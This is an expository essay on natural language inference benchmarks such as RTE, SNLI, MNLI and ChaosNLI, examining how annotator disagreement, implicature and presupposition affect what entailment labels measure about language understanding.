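# Why entailment and contradiction labels can misjudge whether language models understand language as people do

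## What does an entailment or contradiction label record?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how the truth of one sentence bears on the truth of another. The premise is the sentence taken as given, and the hypothesis is the sentence judged against it. Computational linguists have built collections of such pairs since the 1990s, first to check whether programs could handle logical phenomena, then to test the practical inferences that search and question answering need, and from 2015 to train models on hundreds of thousands of examples. People label each pair. The labels that count as correct form the answer key, and a model's score is the share of pairs on which its label matches the key.

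Researchers often treat that score as a measure of how well a model understands language. Whether they should depends on what the people who labeled the examples were judging, and the collections are surprisingly vague about that.

### Three labels, and sometimes two

Most current collections use three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), explained the task to their annotators with the premise "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water." The premise entails the hypothesis "The woman is outside." It contradicts "The woman is in her living room", which cannot be true of the same woman at the same moment. "The woman has brown hair" is neutral because the premise doesn't indicate her hair colour. The entailment label applies only from premise to hypothesis, since a woman who is outside need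 not be on a beach.

The Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of shared tests, began in 2005 with two labels. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini describe 1,367 pairs of short news texts. Half are labelled True, meaning the text entails the hypothesis, and half False, meaning it does not. Some later collections also use binary labels. The Diverse Natural Language Inference Collection (DNC), which Adam Poliak and colleagues released in 2018 to test specific phenomena such as word meaning and factuality, labels every pair as entailment or non-entailment, though parts of it also keep finer labels.

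Merging contradiction with neutral reduces three labels to two, but the merged class then contains different kinds of cases. One DNC premise is "When asked about the restaurant, Jonah said, 'Sauce was tasteless,'" and its hypothesis is "Jonah liked the restaurant." Most readers would conclude that Jonah did not like it much. The label is non-entailment, the same label "Jonah has a sister" would get. In the 2005 RTE data, a text about American Airlines laying off hundreds of flight attendants is paired with the hypothesis that the airline will recall hundreds of them as it adds flights, which is labeled False. Layoffs give no reason to expect a later recall, but they do not rule one out. A system that treated the recall as impossible still scored the same point as one that treated it as an open question.

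The merger also determines which differences of interpretation a test can detect. The premise "Some of the students passed" literally means that at least one student passed, and possibly all of them. On an enriched reading, it also conveys that not all of them did.

| Hypothesis | Reading of "some" | Three-way label | Binary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the students passed | literal | neutral | non-entailment |
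| All of the students passed | enriched | contradiction | non-entailment |
| Not all of the students passed | literal | neutral | non-entailment |
| Not all of the students passed | enriched | entailment | entailment |

Under a binary key, the two readings get the same label when the hypothesis contains "all" but different labels when it contains "not all", so in the second case somebody has to decide which reading is correct.

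### Two definitions of entailment

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis when the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. Let W(p) be the set of situations in which the premise is true, and W(h) the set in which the hypothesis is true. Leaving aside premises that could never be true, the three labels then have exact definitions:

- entailment: W(p) lies wholly inside W(h);
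- contradiction: W(p) and W(h) have no member in common;
- neutral: W(p) lies partly inside W(h) and partly outside it.

A single situation, however unlikely, in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false is enough to rule out an entailment.

Dagan and colleagues wanted a criterion that annotators could apply to news. In their 2005 wording, a text entails a hypothesis if one can infer the hypothesis from the text's meaning, "as would typically be interpreted by people". Later work mostly repeats their 2006 wording, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives as the standard definition in *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011). Under that wording, a text entails a hypothesis if a reader with an ordinary command of the language and ordinary background knowledge would normally conclude from the text that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

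The organisers supplied a pair to which the two definitions give different labels. The text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers acknowledge in PASCAL's guidelines that he could in theory have been severely wounded in the shooting and died months later, in 1994. This possibility makes the pair neutral under the logical definition. But any ordinary reader of the news story would accept the hypothesis without hesitation, and the annotators marked the pair True because their instructions were to accept an inference that is "very probable (but not completely certain)".

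Annotators also ignored tense, because a text and its hypothesis might come from documents of different dates. They therefore labeled a text about the Beatles' pay for sessions at the Cavern Club as entailing "The Beatles perform at Cavern Club at lunchtime", although that sentence was some forty years out of date when the challenge took place.

The working definition is also stricter than logic in one respect. Under the logical definition, any premise entails a hypothesis that is true in every situation, so "A woman is on a beach" entails "Every triangle has three sides." NIST's document excludes such pairs by requiring that the text and knowledge together entail the hypothesis, but that knowledge alone does not. This rule is sensible for a test of reading, since a system should not get credit for a fact it could produce without the text. "Entailment" in these collections is therefore a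 different relation from logical entailment, with some pairs added and others removed.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski observe that language researchers have rarely if ever scored systems directly against the logical definition of entailment. That definition requires words and constructions to have meanings that are set in advance and stay the same in every context, and nobody has a list of such meanings for English.

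### Entailment, implicature and presupposition

Several kinds of inference lead to conclusions that are most likely true but not true in every situation. Some depend on knowledge of the world, as in the cardinal example. Others depend on how people use language, and linguists have simple tests for telling these kinds apart.

The cancellation test checks whether a speaker can take back an inference without contradiction. "Some of the students passed; in fact, all of them did" is coherent, so the inference from "some" to "not all" is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it. "Some of the students passed; in fact, none of them did" is incoherent, because the opening clause entails that at least one student passed. The philosopher Paul Grice, who coined the term "implicature", traced implicatures to an assumption that speakers cooperate. A speaker who knew that all the students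 had passed, and whose listener cared, would have said "all", so the listener concludes from "some" that the speaker was not in a position to say "all". An inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one is called a scalar implicature.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and it can be identified by negating the sentence. "She stopped smoking" conveys that she used to smoke and that she does not smoke now. "She did not stop smoking" still conveys the first inference but not the second, so the first is a presupposition. Trying to cancel the presupposition gives a less clear result. "She stopped smoking; in fact, she never smoked" sounds as bad as an attempt to cancel an entailment, yet "She did not stop smoking, because she never smoked" is acceptable, if a little pedantic.

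The logical label for a presupposition therefore depends on a theory of negation. Take the premise "She did not stop smoking" and the hypothesis "She used to smoke". If the premise counts as true of a woman who never smoked, the pair is neutral. If it is neither true nor false of such a woman, as many philosophers and linguists have held, then the premise is true only if she used to smoke, and the pair is an entailment. Under the working definition, the pair is an entailment whichever theory is right, because a typical reader infers that she used to smoke. But the same label then covers a logical consequence, a presupposition and a probable fact about a shooting, and the answer key doesn't record which is which.

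### The dispute over kinds of inference

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to this in their 2005 paper "Local Textual Inference: Can it be Defined or Circumscribed?" In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's summary, the three wanted a more precise definition of the task, one that limits how much world knowledge may enter an inference and distinguishes entailments from implicatures. They also distinguished conversational implicatures, which arise from using a sentence on a particular occasion, as when a speaker says "some" and implies "not all", from conventional implicatures, which come with a particular word, like the contrast that "but" adds in "poor but honest".

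Christopher Manning answered in 2006 that researchers should not prescribe which inferences a context licenses. He argued that annotation tasks should be natural for people without training, and that language technology should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. One of the organisers' examples from 2005 shows why this view is appealing. Someone asks what Peugeot manufactures, and a system finds the text "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory". A useful system should conclude that Peugeot manufactures cars. That conclusion relies on a presupposition (Peugeot has a car factory) and some knowledge of the world (a company that renovates a car factory probably makes cars in it). A strict logician could reject the inference, but a system that did so would be less helpful to the person asking.

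It is less clear what Manning would have used instead of the semantic definition. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) treats the exchange as part of a wider uncertainty over whether the task belongs to semantics, the study of what sentences mean, or to pragmatics, the study of what people convey by using them. It reports Manning's view that standard semantic theories sometimes do not suit the task, but adds that Manning did not clearly assign it to pragmatics either. Researchers can collect data on "what people naturally infer", but the phrase does not specify which people, or how much they should assume about the speaker.

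*Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*, a reply by Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen from the same year, argues that distinguishing kinds of inference does not require excluding any of them. On this view, the Peugeot pair can stay in the test as long as the annotation shows what the inference is based on.

Manning's position seems better for building a search engine, but the reply to it is hard to reject when the goal is to interpret a score. If two models each miss ten pairs, one because it never draws implicatures and the other because it knows little about factories, they get the same score despite unrelated failures. A dataset can record the kind of inference and still use natural judgements. Manning later co-authored a resource with both sorts of annotation. The FactBank corpus already had annotations of whether the events in a text happened, based on the meanings of words. In *Did It Happen?*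 (2012), de Marneffe, Manning and Potts added pragmatically informed annotations and found that context and world knowledge play a significant part in those judgements.

The large collections followed Manning's approach, but without the extra annotation. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski find no formal consensus in the field, but a clear drift toward natural inferences over rigorous guidelines. Both camps had preferred the word "inference" to "entailment" to avoid suggesting the logician's notion. The task's name did change, but the label is still "entailment".

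### What the SNLI and MNLI annotators read

Two collections have shaped most later work. Samuel Bowman and colleagues released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in 2015. Adina Williams, Nikita Nangia and Bowman released the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI) in 2018, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources. In both, paid online workers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per label.

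SNLI workers saw the caption of a photograph but not the photograph. The instructions asked them to use "only the caption and what you know about the world" to write one caption that is "definitely a true description of the photo", one that "might be a true description" and one that is "definitely a false description". Similarly, the MNLI instructions asked workers to use "only this description and what you know about the world" to write one sentence that is "definitely correct" about the situation or event, one that "might be correct" and one that is "definitely incorrect". Entailment, neutral and contradiction are the researchers' names for these three kinds of sentence.

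Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss the pair "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". If both sentences are about one event, they contradict each other. If they may be about different boats, both can be true and the pair is neutral. The SNLI instructions address this problem by tying both sentences to one imaginary photograph, which makes contradiction the natural answer. A contradiction label in SNLI therefore records that two descriptions cannot fit the same scene, which is a much weaker claim than that they could never both be true.

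The instructions for entailment support two different definitions. "Definitely" suggests the logical standard, under which the remote chance of a cardinal's lingering death would matter, while "what you know about the world" suggests that readers can rely on their ordinary assumptions. The instructions don't cover implicature or presupposition. Given the caption "Some of the children are wearing hats," one worker might offer "Not all of the children are wearing hats" as definitely true, because anyone describing a photograph in which every child wore a hat would have written "all." Another might offer the same sentence as something that might be true, because the caption doesn't strictly rule out that all the children are wearing hats. Both would have followed the instructions. The workers, rather than the researchers, therefore choose between the definitions, and the corpus doesn't record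 how they chose.

Some labels match strict logic, while others seem to record what a reader would naturally conclude. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reprint an MNLI premise, "Historical heritage is very much the theme at Ichidani", with a hypothesis that the original data treat as a valid inference, "Ichidani's historical heritage is important." That conclusion is natural but doesn't follow logically, because a resort can base its theme on unimportant history. In another example from the same collection, a speaker's statement that they have "five children all together" contradicts "I do not have any children", both logically and to an ordinary reader.

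For the test portions of both corpora, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority label went into the answer key. This vote catches careless writing, but it does not show which definition the majority had in mind, and where workers disagree, it leaves the minority's reading out of the key. The organisers of the 2005 challenge had gone further, discarding about a third of their original pairs as disputed or controversial.

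A single label can make a model look more or less human-like than it is. Suppose that most people who read "Some of the students passed" infer that not all of them did, but the answer key is logical, meaning that it counts only what follows from the literal content. If the score is taken as a measure of likeness to people, it underrates a model that draws the same inference as those people and overrates one that reads "some" as "at least one, possibly all". A pragmatic key, which also counts what a speaker would normally be taken to mean, reverses these results. But when the context blocks the implicature, a model that automatically infers "not all" from "some" can get credit under this key for an inference that people would not draw. A binary key merges contradiction and neutral into one answer, so a model can also get the point for an interpretation no reader shares.

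## How often do people agree on the right label?

An answer key with one label per pair is easy to defend if nearly everyone would choose that label. Nobody could check this with the original SNLI and MNLI data, because at most five people labelled each pair. Two later projects collected far more judgements per pair on the same material.

### Fifty ratings per pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five collections: SNLI, MNLI, DNC, the second RTE challenge, and JOCI, a set of common-sense inferences. They showed each pair to 50 paid online raters. The raters indicated how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, by moving a slider rather than choosing a label. The slider ran from definitely false (recorded as −50) to definitely true (50), and the middle meant neither. The raters did not see the numbers.

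The researchers then removed unreliable data. Of 509 workers, 14 gave ratings that correlated too poorly with the others' and another 37 had too few usable answers. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Because some people use much more of a slider's range than others, the researchers also rescaled each person's ratings within a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

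Thirty-nine people will always give slightly different slider positions, and the spread alone doesn't show that they understood the pair differently. If there is one right answer and people miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer. If readers fall into groups, a mixture of several bell curves should fit better:

- one answer plus noise: p(x) = N(x; μ, σ²)
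- several groups: p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Here x is a rating, N is a bell curve with a given mean and variance, and the weights w are the shares of ratings in each group. Adding curves almost always improves a model's fit to the data it was fitted on, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings per pair and compared the probability each model gave them. The mixture was allowed to have just one curve.

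One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of them, the mixture had a second curve that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Third groups of any size were rare. Where the mixture used extra curves, they tended to predict the held-back ratings better, which random carelessness would not produce. The 20% is not an exact count of pairs that split people into two groups, because two bell curves can also fit a single lopsided distribution, and answers near the end of a slider tend to be lopsided.

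Raters sometimes disagree about a label even though neither side seems careless. The paper opens with a pair on which they disagreed strongly, apparently because some drew an implicature and others did not. On other pairs, they disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, or whether something must have happened if a person "confesses that" it did.

Raters disagreed more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context, which suggests that people don't disagree only because isolated sentences leave too much open. This test used a smaller set, about 100 pairs according to Pavlick in *NLI-variation-data*. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by swapping one word. Raters saw the two words alone, the two sentences, or the hypothesis with a whole paragraph as its premise. The average variance was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

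Variance rose with longer texts, and so did the mixture's log-likelihood advantage over the single curve, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could raise the variance by itself, but tiredness should scatter the answers rather than sort them into groups. In one case, raters agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group moved towards contradiction and a smaller one stayed near neutral. The researchers call this experiment exploratory, and suggest that people share default readings of single words but not of whole passages, where they have to guess the writer's point.

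### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) used the three usual labels in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, so their new labels can be compared directly with the original ones. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items. The most common new label differed from the original label in 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

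Those rates are higher than they would be for the full datasets, because Nie and colleagues deliberately chose items with low initial agreement, on which exactly three of the five original labels matched. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set, each of which has about 10,000 items. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because this calculation counts every item outside ChaosNLI as unchanged.

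Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's ratings matched the original labels much less often. When they divided the slider into three equal parts, the majority of raters agreed with the original label on 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MNLI pairs. However, they drew their pairs from the training data, where most labels come only from the person who wrote the hypothesis, and they asked raters about likelihood instead of having them choose among three categories.

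To measure disagreement on a single item, Nie and colleagues used entropy. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose label i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when everyone chooses the same label and highest when the three labels are equally popular. The paper does not state the base of its logarithm. With base 2, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

One SNLI premise describes someone gliding at sunrise, strapped to a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is using the parachute to fall to safety. Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral:

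H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

Another premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Here 93 people chose neutral and 7 chose entailment:

H = −(0.93 × log₂ 0.93 + 0.07 × log₂ 0.07) ≈ 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 bits

The old label for both items was entailment. That label was wrong for the headphones item, where a different one represents the readers well. No single label would represent them fairly on the parachute item.

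Chance explains some of these errors. One of the five original votes belonged to the worker who wrote the hypothesis. If that worker meant it as an entailment but only 7% of other people would accept it as one, exactly two of the four remaining workers will still choose entailment in about one in 40 such pairs. Entailment then has three of the five votes, and the wrong label goes into the answer key. The instructions may also have mattered, since the SNLI workers, unlike the ChaosNLI workers, were imagining a photograph.

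Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the splits in ChaosNLI. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy items, and Nie and colleagues later blocked another 14% for poor performance. They also mixed in control items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and workers' accuracy on these settled at around 92%. However, anyone who got a control item wrong saw the "correct" label and a reminder to concentrate. The screening removes people who click at random, but it also favours people who already interpret the task as the majority does.

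The accuracy of language models from 2020 fell from about 90% on the items where people agreed most (those with the lowest entropy) to about 50% on the items where they agreed least, close to what a system would get by always choosing the most common label. The low accuracy is weak evidence that the models failed to understand, because when people split evenly between two labels, a randomly chosen person also matches the answer key only half the time.

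Nie and colleagues also had a separate crowd give 100 labels to each of 200 items from each set, and compared the crowd's majority label for each item with both answer keys. They scored RoBERTa-large, the best model in the comparison, on all the items in each set.

| Items | Answer key | Second crowd's majority | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | old label | 78% | 75% |
| SNLI | new majority | 94% | 79% |
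| MNLI | old label | 66% | 67% |
| MNLI | new majority | 86% | 64% |

On the MNLI items, the model scores as well as a crowd of people under the old answer key, but 22 points below the crowd under the new one. The model's answers are the same in both rows.

### Ten sources of disagreement

Neither study explains much about why people disagree. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and 60 others on which the original annotators had reached no majority. They identified ten sources of disagreement and grouped them by whether they arose from the sentences, the guidelines or the annotators' behaviour. An item could have more than one source. The counts below are for the ChaosNLI items, and the last column gives the share of those items on which at least 80 of 100 people still chose the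 same label.

| Group | Source | What can divide people | Items | 80 or more agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Lexical | what a word covers | 124 | 18% |
| Sentences | Implicature | whether to count what the writer suggests | 24 | 13% |
| Sentences | Presupposition | whether to accept what the premise takes for granted | 12 | 0% |
| Sentences | Probabilistic enrichment | whether a likely conclusion is likely enough | 165 | 13% |
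| Sentences | Imperfection | how to read a typo or fragment | 22 | 23% |
| Guidelines | Coreference | whether both sentences concern the same person or event | 75 | 15% |
| Guidelines | Temporal reference | when the hypothesis has to be true | 12 | 25% |
| Guidelines | Interrogative hypothesis | how to judge a question true or false | 15 | 20% |
| Behaviour | Minimally added content | whether to overlook a small unsupported detail | 51 | 25% |
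| Behaviour | High overlap | whether similar wording is enough for entailment | 8 | 0% |

A logical answer key and a pragmatic one would differ on the implicature cases. In one, the premise is that cheap papyrus is sold all over Egypt, but "some of the most authentic" is sold at the Pharaonic Village in Cairo. The hypothesis is that the village is the only place to buy authentic papyrus. A reader who takes "some" to mean "some but not all" will choose contradiction, while a reader who takes it literally can choose neutral. Three of the five original annotators chose contradiction. In a presupposition case, the premise is the question "What changed?" and the hypothesis is "Nothing changed." The question presupposes that something changed, yet 76 people chose neutral and only 20 chose contradiction.

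Other disagreements are artefacts of the task. For the premise "Where is art?" and the hypothesis "What is the place of virtue?", 59 people chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction. They had no definition of contradiction between questions to settle which label was right. Annotators seem most careless when the premise and hypothesis share many words. In one such item, the premise describes something as sounding "convincing" in the mouths of white townsfolk, and the hypothesis is that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. Sixty-eight people labelled this entailment, though the premise doesn't state what the townsfolk think.

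Of the 508 source tags in the table, 68% concern the sentences, 20% the guidelines and 12% annotator behaviour. Implicature and presupposition together make up only 7%. Experts assigned the tags by judging what could divide readers, and nobody asked the ChaosNLI workers for their reasons. The sample also depends on what MNLI workers wrote, so a test built entirely around "some" or "if" could have a very different mix of tags.

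The same split can have different causes. In one pair, a character says "It's absurd but I can't help it" and Sir James nods. The hypothesis that Sir James thinks it's absurd got 63 votes for entailment and 35 for neutral. Annotators may all have understood the scene the same way and thought it fairly likely that Sir James agreed, but differed over whether "fairly likely" is enough for entailment. In the papyrus example, readers differ over what the sentence conveys. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that a label distribution can represent a degree of belief in cases like the Sir James example, but not in cases like the papyrus one.

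They also tested two ways for a model to report such cases. They trained one version of RoBERTa to choose among the usual labels and a fourth, "Complicated". Another version could assign several of the usual labels at once. For this version, a label counted as correct if at least 20 of 100 people, or two of the original five, had chosen it.

"Complicated" was the hardest label to predict. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "Complicated" answers that were right with the share of complicated items it found, was 62, against 67 to 76 for the other three. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute this to the variety of the items, since a vague word, a broken sentence and an implicature have little in common. The multiple-label version recovered 83% of the labels people had used, averaged over the three labels. It gave exactly the right set on 59% of items, but on only 46% of items with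 two correct labels and 11% of those with three. Some misses depend on the cutoff. For "Oh, sorry, wrong church" and the hypothesis that someone entered the wrong church, the model gave both entailment and neutral, which counted as an error because neutral had 17 votes instead of the required 20. Multiple labels seem the better choice, because "Complicated" doesn't show which readings are competing.

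### Ambiguity in the text and habits of the annotator

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that systems should look for ambiguity before they judge inference. A system would first decide whether a pair is ambiguous and in what way, then write out the possible readings and label each one. They want to focus on disagreement that comes from the sentences themselves, arguing that better instructions can fix gaps in the guidelines and that annotators' habits may simply be mistakes. They concede that no established method can separate these causes, and that no dataset yet marks the type of ambiguity in each pair.

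Jayaweera and Dorr's implicature example shows how hard it is to separate disagreement caused by the language from disagreement caused by the guidelines. The premise says that an organisation "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people" when a new building opens, and the hypothesis says that it already has a waiting list. Jayaweera and Dorr attribute the split between entailment and neutral to the language itself. But an instruction to accept only what the premise states would settle the label, and so would an instruction to accept any plausible suggestion, if the waiting list is plausible, which is debatable. As is usual with implicatures, the sentence leaves room for an inference and the guidelines don't specify whether that inference counts.

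Logical words such as "not", "every", "few" and "most" change which inferences are valid, but they explain only a few percent of the variation in entropy between items in ChaosNLI. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, measured this on all 3,113 of its SNLI and MNLI items, using a program that tags such words. Hypotheses containing them attracted slightly more disagreement, but that difference was sensitive to the program's tagging errors. Some highly disputed items contain none of the words the program counts as logical. For the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis that some of them are very unhelpful, 25 people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction, which gives an entropy of 1.51 bits. Some readers take "can be" to suggest that the offices are not always helpful. Choi's program does not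 handle conditionals, so the result does not cover "if".

Some of the variation in labels comes from the annotators. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the reasons people wrote for their labels in two sets of MNLI items. They found that some people gave the same kind of reason but chose different labels. For example, two annotators might both explain that the premise doesn't mention something, but one chooses neutral and the other contradiction. They may well have read the sentences the same way and disagreed about what the labels mean.

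Individual annotators also differed markedly in how often they chose neutral. In one of the sets, the same four people labelled every item, and the share they called neutral ranged from 44% to nearly 60%. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also attributes such differences in that set to the annotators and not only to the items. Someone who often chooses neutral may require stronger proof before accepting an entailment, and the two definitions of entailment in use allow for that.

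Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed that set, presented in *VariErr NLI*, to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Annotators first explained each label they gave to 500 MNLI items, then judged in a second round whether each label and explanation made sense together. These judgments give a better reason to discard a label than the fact that few annotators chose it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) draws a similar distinction in statistical terms, between which label an annotator believes is right and how reliably they give that label. This separates an annotator who consistently holds an unusual interpretation from one who shares the common interpretation but selects the wrong label by accident.

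The most recent evidence comes from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), which used 225 SNLI items originally labeled neutral. Five annotators judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph that the caption describes. Average entropy was 0.47 bits with captions and 0.54 with photographs, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, even though a photograph can show details that a caption omits, such as what someone is wearing. Disagreement decreased on 63 items and increased on 85. The items were not a random sample, since Riedler and colleagues balanced them by the labels that earlier annotators had given the photographs, but the result fits what Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found when they added paragraphs.

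The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. With captions, the average was 5.4 on unanimous items and 4.7 on items that split three to two. People on both sides of a split were mostly fairly sure of their answers, so they probably weren't guessing.

The studies suggest that most disagreement on these tasks comes from differences in interpretation, broadly defined to include how likely a conclusion must be before it counts as entailed. Differences over implicature and presupposition account for a small part of the disagreement in general collections. Some labels are mistakes, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

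### What agreement leaves open

Agreement on a label doesn't guarantee agreement on the meaning. Riedler and colleagues compared explanations for the 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 of 850 cases, a person kept the same label for the photograph but gave a different reason for it. The two judgements would look identical in an answer key that records only the label.

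People can also agree on an answer that the premise does not support. One MNLI premise gives the percentage of a hospital company's beds that are empty. The hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report", and 97 of 100 people chose entailment, although the premise mentions no report. In another item, the premise is that technological advances generally come in waves, and 82 people accepted that advances in electronics do too. Both answers are natural enough, but they would be wrong under a logical answer key.

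No one asked the writers of the premises what they had meant, either. In Jiang and de Marneffe's example of an imperfect item, the premise is a garbled fragment about profit and the hypothesis is "Our profit has not been good." Ninety people chose neutral, probably because they could see no connection between the two. This is one of the more reliable labels in the collection by the usual measure, but it doesn't show what the writer was trying to say about the profit.

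## Should "some" be scored as "not all"?

Implicatures caused few of the disagreements in the general collections, partly because those collections contain few clear cases of them. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, gave 200 MNLI pairs to three experts in semantics and pragmatics, and two or more agreed on an implicature in only 3 pairs. To test how a model handles "some", researchers therefore have to write items for the purpose and decide whether "not all" counts as a correct conclusion, which depends on when people draw it.

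### The inference in six steps

Suppose a teacher tells a colleague, "Some of the students passed." Spelled out in full, Grice's account of how the colleague gets to "not all" runs like this:

1. The teacher said "some".
2. The teacher could have said "all", which would have been more informative and no harder to say.
3. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs.
4. So the teacher does not believe that all of the students passed.
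5. The teacher knows the results, and so has a belief about "all" one way or the other.
6. So the teacher believes that not all of the students passed.

If B(p) means that the teacher believes p, step 4 is ¬B(all) and step 5 is B(all) ∨ B(not all). Together they imply step 6, B(not all). But the teacher's sentence does not guarantee step 5. *Development of Quantitative and Temporal Scalar Implicatures in a Felicity Judgment Task* explicitly states this assumption, that the listener has to suppose the speaker has an opinion about the "all" sentence.

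If the teacher has marked ten of thirty papers and all ten passed, step 5 is false, because the teacher believes neither that everyone passed nor that anyone failed. A colleague who knows about the unmarked papers should stop at step 4.

The derivation can also fail at step 2, when "all" is not a serious alternative. *SIGA* (Nizamani, Schuster and Demberg, 2024) gives the example "You sound like you have some small ones in the background." Listeners don't wonder whether the person has all the small ones.

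An NLI label also requires the reader to trust that the teacher is right, because the hypothesis is about the students, not the teacher's beliefs. Most test items don't mention a speaker. One premise in Jeretič and colleagues' test is "Some skateboards tipped over", which doesn't indicate who is speaking or whether they looked at all the skateboards. Under a pragmatic key, labeling "Not all skateboards tipped over" as an entailment means assuming that the speaker is informed and that the listener cares about the rest of the skateboards.

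### How often people make the inference

Ira Noveck tested people with sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks," which are true if "some" is read literally and false if it means "some but not all". In *When children are more logical than adults* (2001), French speakers judged sentences of this kind containing "certains", a French word for "some". Children aged 8 and 10 accepted them as true 89% of the time and adults 41%, according to *Some Pieces Are Missing*. The children would therefore outscore the adults if answers were marked by the literal meaning. Noveck described the adults as "equivocal", and Katsos (2017) reports that there were only 15 of them, so the 41% is a rough figure.

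In another of Noveck's experiments, training on a reasoning task made adults stop inferring "not must be" from "might be". Annotators who label hundreds of pairs in a row may similarly start to read sentences more literally.

Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, compared two explanations of how adults get from "some" to "not all". In one, the inference is automatic, whatever the context. In the other, people work it out from the context, with some effort. Participants who answered "false" to sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" took longer than those who answered "true", as Huang and Snedeker (2018) report in *Some inferences still take time*. The delay fits the effort explanation better, though other researchers have since found cases where the inference seems to be immediate.

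Someone who accepts the elephant sentence may still have noticed the implicature. Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, argue that 5- and 6-year-olds notice when a speaker says too little but tolerate it. Given a three-point scale, the children chose the middle value for such sentences. A test with only "true" and "false" records this tolerance as a literal reading. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* likewise finds that the number of available answers changes how often researchers infer implicatures, which also matters when comparing binary and three-way NLI keys.

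The rate also depends heavily on the words. *Scalar diversity* (Bob van Tiel, Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues, 2016) tested 43 pairs of weaker and stronger words. The share of people who drew the inference ranged from 4% for seven of the pairs to 100% for two, according to Ronai and Xiang (2022). Almost 90% went from "some" to "not all", but fewer than 40% went from "good" to "not excellent". A pragmatic key that treats every such pair alike will match how most people read "some" but not how most people read "good". *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) warns that treating enrichment as a uniform target hides this variation between words.

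The 90% doesn't necessarily conflict with Noveck's finding that 41% of adults accepted the giraffe sentences, because the tasks differ. Someone can conclude "not all" from a stranger's "some" and still be reluctant to call "Some giraffes have long necks" false.

Adjectives are harder still to score, even when we know what the writer meant. Nizamani and colleagues collected web sentences such as "These shows were good, but not great" and deleted the last three words. Crowd workers then read the shortened text in context and rated how likely a reader would be to believe "These shows were great". The researchers converted the ratings to labels and had experts check them. Every writer had explicitly denied the stronger word, yet of the 1,009 pairs in the final set, 475 were labeled contradiction, 416 entailment and 118 neutral. A logical key would label all of them neutral, since "good" neither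 guarantees "great" nor rules it out. That key would match the readers' labels on 12% of the pairs, and a key that always applied the implicature would match on 47%.

Neither key matches those percentages well, but the percentages are not representative of adjectives in general. The pairs include "uncommon" and "rare", which many readers probably treat as the same thing. Nizamani and colleagues also dropped about 500 of their original 1,600 items because no more than 60% of the raters agreed on a label, which may have removed many uncertain cases.

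### One pair, two labels

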